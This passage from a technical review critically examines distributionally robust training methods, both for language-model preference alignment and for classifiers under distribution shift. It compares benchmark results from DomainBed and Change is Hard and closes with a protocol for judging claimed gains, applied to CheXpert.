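The ranges for DPO-PRO cover three radii. A reward model scored the answers, and the win rate is the share of answers that scored higher than the preferred response in the dataset. Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO has the highest win rate at every noise level, but with 30% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO has the highest (29.1%) and plain DPO also does better than DPO-PRO.

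The gain with 60% of labels flipped is also less impressive than it looks. At that rate most training labels are wrong, so the best response is to ignore them. Every q then lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and at the largest radius DPO-PRO's best margin is zero for every pair. In the setting with the highest win rate, the best solution is therefore to leave the model unchanged. The comparison omits the obvious baseline, which is the model before preference training.

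Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to write reward functions for a maternal health programme, and used an AI judge. Without added noise, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Robustness can explain a smaller loss from noise but not a gain of 29 points, so these figures probably contain a lot of random variation.

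*Regression to relative reward.* Sahu and Wells start from REBEL, which trains the policy by least squares to make the change in the log-probability ratio of two responses match the difference in their rewards. They apply KL, chi-square and Wasserstein ambiguity sets to this squared error. Under linear rewards and other simplifying assumptions, they prove that the squared error in the parameters falls in proportion to d/n, for d parameters and n comparisons, while earlier analyses of robust DPO gave √(d/n). With 100 parameters and 10,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.01 and 0.1, before constants. They report better results than earlier robust and non-robust methods on generating text that expresses particular emotions, on a benchmark that mixes several reward scores, and on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers.

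*Token-level robust optimization.* *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) splits each answer into spans at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, then applies a KL or chi-square ambiguity set to the span losses. A span has a high loss when its tokens turned out worse than the model's average, so the method puts the most weight on discouraging bad passages. Training takes about 16% longer than with RTO.

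The gains don't fit the explanation that DRTO protects against distribution shift. DRTO's largest gain in mathematics, 5.5 points, came on GSM8K, the grade-school test closest to the training data, and its smallest came on the Spanish translation of the same test. When the training data came from GSM8K itself, the gain disappeared (79.8% for chi-square DRTO, 80.2% for RTO). In programming, ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored 40.5% on the new problems, the same as KL DRTO and slightly more than chi-square DRTO. Each result comes from a single training run.

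TPO works at three levels, combining worst-group weights, moved prompt embeddings and flipped labels, each with its own radius. Most of its gain comes from moving the prompt embeddings. In the test that combined all three shifts, the prompt component alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 79.9% for the full method. The group component alone, which is Ramesh and colleagues' method, gained 0.6 points over DPO under a shift in the group mix and nothing on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On that Llama model, plain DPO also ranked above Dr. DPO and WDPO. The groups came from clustering prompts and responses, not from information about people, so these results are weak evidence about real annotator groups.

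Jian and Yang also tested the methods on deliberately flipped labels. Random flips favoured rDPO, which assumes that kind of error. When an attacker flipped the clearest comparisons, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO was best at high ones.

Three of the four papers simulate the preference shift and, in at least some tests, take preference labels from reward models. Jin and colleagues use real changes in language and difficulty and check the answers automatically, but they measure reasoning, not agreement with people. None of the four papers reports a test in which a new population of users judged the answers.

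### Is the worst-off group the right one to serve?

Suppose two groups want different styles of answer to the same question. Each person gets a reward of 1 for their group's preferred style and 0 for the other. The prompt doesn't identify the person's group, but the model can vary its style at random. The table shows how often it should use the majority's style under three rules.

| Rule | Minority is 10% of users | Minority is 1% of users |
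|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 100% | 100% |
| Highest product of everyone's expected rewards (Nash welfare) | 90% | 99% |
| Highest reward for the worst-off group (max-min) | 50% | 50% |

Averaging ignores the minority's preferences, whereas max-min gives 1% of users as much influence as the other 99%. Max-min would give the same influence to a cluster of careless or malicious annotators if the algorithm classified them as a group. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that max-min may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that compromises between max-min and averaging.

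Preference labels don't determine which group is worst off. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the minority's rewards would fit the data equally well if both were lowered by 1. Max-min would then use the minority's style every time. Measuring how far each group falls short of its own best answer removes this ambiguity, and gives the minority's style 50% of the time with either set of rewards.

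Defenders of max-min can reply that averaging isn't neutral either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors already follows an implicit aggregation rule. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes building Nash or egalitarian welfare into reward modelling. But the objections to averaging don't favor max-min over other alternatives. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists max-min with population weighting, consensus, random choice and user choice as rules with different normative priorities, and argues that high-stakes uses may require the public to help choose one.

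Max-min can also serve the worst-off group less well than another rule would, even though it is designed to help that group. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared ways of combining rewards from several groups. In one setting, training on the lowest reward made the groups almost equal but left the worst-served group with an alignment score of 0.28, compared with 0.31 under an adaptive rule. *MPO* (2025) argues that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

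Another approach is to adapt the model to each user instead of seeking one answer that suits everybody. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that no aggregation of differing preferences is value-neutral. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2025) adapt answers to each user without retraining the model. Their method generates answers for several preferences close to the user's, then keeps the answer that a reward model scores highest for the user's actual preference. Its answers won up to 69% of comparisons against those from a baseline that generated the same number of answers directly for the user's preference.

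Personalization settles disputes about style more easily than disputes about harm. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should first set an objective floor, and accepts that this rules out many preferences people really have. A floor would keep max-min from serving a group whose preferences fall below it, but someone still has to decide where to set the floor and which groups count. Those decisions are easier to examine when developers name the groups in advance than when an algorithm infers them from the labels.

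## Testing whether robust training helps under distribution shift

Researchers who propose a robust method usually test it on shifts they chose, against baselines they tuned. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups instead ran many methods under a common protocol, and DRO performed much worse than it had in the original papers. Its results depend heavily on the kind of shift.

### How much of a drop comes from the shift

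If a model is right on 80% of new examples from its training distribution and on 60% in new conditions, some or all of the 20-point gap may arise because the new conditions are harder for any model. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, gives the example of a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and tested on photographs of North American ones. Wheat heads are harder to detect where they grow close together, and planting density differs between regions.

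The remedy is to keep the test data fixed and change the training data. If a model trained on both European and North American fields scores 68% on the same North American test, the shift accounts for only 8 of the 20 points lost. A robust method trained only on European fields has about 8 points to gain. *WILDS* uses this comparison where enough labelled data from the new conditions are available.

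Real shifts can greatly reduce a model's performance. In one of the datasets, the task is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. An ERM model's average F1 score across species was 47.0 on new photographs from the training cameras and 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. The cameras were assigned at random, so both sets should be about equally hard.

### New domains

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used their test suite, DomainBed, to compare nine methods on seven image datasets (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). Each dataset has several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and tested on the hidden one. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

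Group DRO treated each training domain as a group. The table gives average accuracy on the hidden domains, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.1% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.0% |
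| DomainNet | 41.2% | 33.7% |
| Average | 67.0% | 65.5% |

Three quarters of group DRO's deficit comes from DomainNet. Some of DomainNet's domains may be hard for any model, and group DRO would then concentrate on them because it minimizes the highest domain loss. But invariant risk minimization, which doesn't weight domains by their loss, also did badly there (35.7%), so this may not be the whole explanation.

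None of the other eight methods beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM beat the best published results on four of the datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images. They add that the same techniques might improve competing methods.

The rule for choosing settings mattered more than the method:

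| Settings chosen on | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| Labelled data from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% |

ERM outperforms DRO under every tuning rule. But comparing DRO tuned on the test domain with ERM tuned on the training domains would show a 1.4-point gain for DRO.

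The second row also gives a reason not to choose a radius by leaving out one group at a time when there are only three groups. About four fifths of ERM's drop under this rule comes from Colored MNIST, which has only three domains. With one domain held out for testing and another for validation, each model trains on a single domain.

### Known groups in new proportions

Group DRO has performed better when the test data contain the same groups as the training data. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each method and reran the best one with three random seeds. The table gives test accuracy when group labels are available. In this case, they chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test data, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for every method.

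| Dataset | Average, ERM → group DRO | Worst group, ERM → group DRO | Worst group, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1 → 88.8% | 69.1 → 78.6% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 95.1 → 91.4% | 62.6 → 89.0% | 89.7% |
| CivilComments | 85.4 → 81.8% | 63.7 → 70.6% | 72.5% |
| MultiNLI | 80.9 → 81.1% | 66.8 → 76.0% | 68.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 91.3 → 91.0% | 82.6 → 85.6% | 85.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 78.2 → 76.9% | 68.9 → 74.4% | 71.6% |
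| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 86.9 → 78.9% | 50.2 → 74.5% | 75.7% |
| CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) | 98.3 → 84.0% | 0.0 → 19.3% | 19.4% |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | 91.1 → 76.1% | 18.7 → 72.6% | 60.5% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 84.5 → 83.2% | 37.6 → 37.8% | 41.9% |
| ImageNetBG (altered backgrounds) | 88.4 → 87.3% | 81.0 → 78.2% | 81.0% |
| Living17 (unseen subtypes) | 28.2 → 27.2% | 8.7 → 9.7% | 8.7% |

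(The summary table in the paper gives quite different figures for MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17, so its averages over all datasets seem to mix different measures.)

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on eleven of the twelve datasets, though by almost nothing on NICO++ and Living17. Reweighting the groups, which does not optimize for the worst case, did at least as well as group DRO on eight. MultiNLI is an exception, as it was for Idrissi and colleagues. ERM may also be undertuned here. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings and got 85.5% with ERM, higher than group DRO's 78.6% in this table.

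Yang and colleagues also ran group DRO without the attribute labels, using only the classes as groups. On MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy fell from 76.0% to 64.1%, below ERM's 66.4% in that setting. On MIMIC-CXR, it fell from 74.4% to 67.4%, compared with 68.6% for ERM. Model selection changed too, but ERM's results moved by less than half a point, so selection is unlikely to explain the fall. The algorithm was the same in both runs, but the ambiguity set now allowed only the class proportions to vary, while the worst-off groups also differed from the rest in their attributes.

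### What the ambiguity set can reach

Because group DRO's set contains only mixtures of the training groups, it covers some kinds of shift and not others.

| Kind of shift | Example | Is the shift in group DRO's set? | ERM → group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known groups in new proportions | More blond men in CelebA | Yes | 62.6 → 89.0% (worst group) |
| New domain | A style of picture missing from training in PACS | Only if the new domain resembles a mixture of the old ones | 85.7 → 84.1% |
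| Changed inputs | New backgrounds in ImageNetBG | No | 81.0 → 78.2% (worst class) |
| Changed relation between inputs and labels | Color predicts the label differently in Colored MNIST | No, if the groups are the domains | 52.0 → 52.0% |

A Wasserstein set is the more natural choice when the inputs change, but neither benchmark includes one. The evidence on these sets still comes from small experiments, such as Wen and Yang's tests on electricity data and handwritten digits.

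How the user defines the groups can determine whether the ambiguity set includes a change in the relation between a feature and the label. In a simplified version of Colored MNIST, the color of a digit agrees with its label in 90% of images in one training domain and 80% in another. Any mixture of the two domains has an agreement between 80% and 90%, so a test domain with 10% agreement lies outside the set. If the groups are instead the four combinations of color and label, their mixtures can have any agreement from 0% to 100%. Group DRO then discourages the model from relying on color, just as it discourages relying on the background in Waterbirds.

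Such regrouping does not help when the relationship between the informative part of the input and the label changes. Suppose 80% of the training patients with a certain set of symptoms had influenza, and a new virus with the same symptoms may now be spreading. A CVaR set that lets any patient count up to three times can raise the share without influenza from 20% to 60%. The share with influenza can then be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Under logarithmic loss, DRO chooses the most uncertain forecast in that range, which is 50%. This forecast protects against the new virus but discards what the training data showed about the symptoms. A few dozen test results from current patients would instead show which way the share had moved.

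All these results, including the medical ones, come from images and text. They may not carry over to tabular data such as loan applications, where ensembles of decision trees are often the strongest ordinary method.

### Is DRO too conservative?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *ODP-Bench* that DRO suffers from over-pessimism. They don't test this, but we can check it against Yang and colleagues' figures, in which group DRO had lower average accuracy than ERM on ten of the twelve datasets. The median change was a loss of 1.3 points, which many users would accept, but the loss was 8 points on CheXpert and 14 to 15 on CXRMultisite and MIMICNotes.

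Robust training can also make precision and calibration worse. On CelebA, the lowest precision of any class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%, and the calibration error, which is the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 3.3% to 8.0%. On the datasets that Yang and colleagues plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their least precise class.

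Few users will meet group DRO's worst case, a population made up entirely of one group, so it is more useful to ask how large a shift has to be before the robust model has higher average accuracy than the standard model. Blond men make up about 0.9% of the photographs in CelebA. If they are the worst group under both models and the other groups keep their relative sizes, their share would have to rise to about 13%.

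Results on MIMICNotes are similar. The task is to predict from clinical notes which patients will die, and about 9.5% of them do. ERM predicts survival for almost every patient. The published averages imply that it identifies about 21% of the deaths, while group DRO identifies about 77%. But group DRO also wrongly predicts death for about 24% of the survivors, compared with about 2% for ERM. Deaths would have to triple, to about 29% of patients, before group DRO made fewer total errors than ERM.

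A hospital may well consider a missed death much worse than a false alarm. At the current death rate, group DRO is the better choice if a missed death is at least four times as bad. But the two models rank patients about equally well. The chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived is 85.3% for ERM and 85.0% for group DRO. Lowering ERM's risk threshold for predicting death would therefore probably have achieved most of the gain without retraining.

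The criticism that robust training is too pessimistic applies most strongly to ambiguity sets that use no knowledge of the shift. On CheXpert, CVaR training lowered average accuracy by 20.7 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 7.7. Group DRO, which had labels for the relevant groups, lowered average accuracy by 8.0 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 24.3. Lam and Wang found that lasting gains on unshifted data need correct side information, and group labels seem to play a similar role on CheXpert.

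Wen and Yang similarly criticize the usual approximations to Wasserstein sets because they can include many distributions that are inconsistent with the training data. Their generative sets are meant to exclude these distributions. Data augmentation is a simpler way to use knowledge of the shift. Someone who expects lighting to change can train on images with altered brightness and average the loss over them instead of optimizing for the worst case.

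### What pretraining changes

Yang and colleagues also varied the data a network had trained on before it learned the task. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a vision transformer, a common type of image network, with ERM and with deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer on balanced data.

| Pretraining images | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, last layer refitted | CheXpert, ERM | CheXpert, last layer refitted |
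|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (ImageNet-1K) | 51.2% | 80.4% | 40.4% | 70.1% |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21K) | 69.9% | 87.2% | 47.5% | 69.1% |
| 3.6 billion (Instagram) | 82.7% | 87.5% | 48.7% | 72.5% |

The benefit of refitting shrinks from 29 points to 5 on Waterbirds as the pretraining data grow, but it is still 24 points on CheXpert with the largest collection. A plausible reason is that billions of public photographs include many birds in unusual places but few chest X-rays. The amount of data alone does not determine the result, since a network pretrained to match 2.3 billion images with their captions reached only 39.6% on Waterbirds with ERM.

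These experiments did not include group DRO, so they show only that better pretraining can leave less for any robust method to fix. More recent benchmarks have not filled the gap. Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that had already finished training. Yu and colleagues provide 1,444 trained models, some of which started from large pretrained networks, but use them to test ten ways to predict, from unlabelled data, how accurate a model will be in new conditions. The predictions were good for artificial corruptions such as added noise and generally poor for natural shifts. Checking whether a model still works after a natural shift therefore still requires some labelled data from the new conditions.

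### Were the tests fair to DRO?

Defenders of DRO can reply that DomainBed tests group DRO on shifts its guarantee doesn't cover. A cartoon domain is not a mixture of photographs and sketches, so it lies outside the ambiguity set when it is held out of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz partly agree. They ask why anyone should expect a network to classify cartoons after seeing only realistic photographs, and they point out that every method in the comparison relies on an assumption about the shift that nobody can test in advance.

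That is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a method before knowing what will change. It also doesn't apply to the datasets with known groups, where the ambiguity set contains the shift. Group DRO does beat ERM on those datasets, but reweighting usually performs as well.

### A protocol for judging a claimed gain

1. *Tune every method equally.* Give each one the same number of settings, the same network and the same augmentation. The number must also be large enough for ERM to do well.
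2. *Include a balanced-data baseline.* If subsampling or reweighting does as well as DRO, the gain comes from balance. For classification, also try changing ERM's decision threshold.
3. *Choose settings without labels from the test domain.* *WILDS* uses a third set of domains for this, for example photographs from cameras that appear in neither the training nor the test data. Without group labels, accuracy on the worst class is a good substitute. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it cost an average of 2.4 points of worst-group accuracy compared with the best possible choice, while overall accuracy cost 10.2. The validation data should also be as unbalanced as they would be in practice. Delzer and Bender point out that many earlier evaluations had plenty of minority examples for validation, which makes tuning easier than it really is.
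4. *Use several seeds, and repeat the tuning as well as the final training.* Otherwise one method may win because its random search happened to find a good setting. Report the size of the worst group too, because seeds do not capture the sampling error in a small test set.
5. *Report average and worst-group results together,* along with precision if false alarms matter.
6. *Check that the test shift lies in the set.* For group DRO, measure ERM's accuracy in each group on held-out training data and average these figures using the test proportions. If two groups have accuracies of 90% and 60% and the test data contain equal numbers of each, the prediction is 75%. An actual accuracy of 74% suggests that only the proportions changed. An accuracy of 62% means that something changed within the groups, which group DRO does not guard against.

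For a chi-square set, step 6 can also use the radius. If the group shares change from α_g to β_g and nothing else changes, the smallest radius for which the set contains the shift is Σ β_g²/α_g − 1. If blond men rise from 0.9% to 13% of the photographs, this radius is about 1.6, far larger than any radius meant to cover sampling error.

### The protocol applied to CheXpert

In Yang and colleagues' results, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy on CheXpert by 24.3 points, from 50.2% to 74.5%.

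Each method was tuned over only 16 hyperparameter settings, and ERM's result varied by 3.8 points between seeds, so a wider search might have found a better ERM model.

*Balanced data.* Reweighting the groups reached 75.7%, and sampling equally from every group reached 75.3%. Both are slightly higher than group DRO.

The headline figures fail the selection step because the paper used test labels to choose the model. But it also reports results without attribute labels, with settings chosen by worst-class accuracy on validation data. There, ERM scored 41.7%, group DRO 74.7%, reweighting 73.7% and balanced sampling 74.3%. The last three methods still outperform ERM by at least 32 points and are still within a point of each other.

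Group DRO varied by only 0.2 points over three seeds, but all three runs used the same tuned hyperparameters. Yu and colleagues list 661 test images for the worst group of this dataset, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, larger than any of the differences between group DRO and the balancing methods.

*Average and worst.* Average accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.9%, and the lowest class precision from 37.6% to 28.3%.

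Every group in the test data also appears in training, so group DRO's ambiguity set includes new proportions of these groups. The paper doesn't report ERM's accuracy for each group on held-out training data, so readers can't rule out changes within the groups.

The gain over ERM is therefore probably real, but these results give no evidence that it comes from training against a worst case. Sampling equally from the two classes gives almost the same worst-group accuracy and needs no attribute labels.
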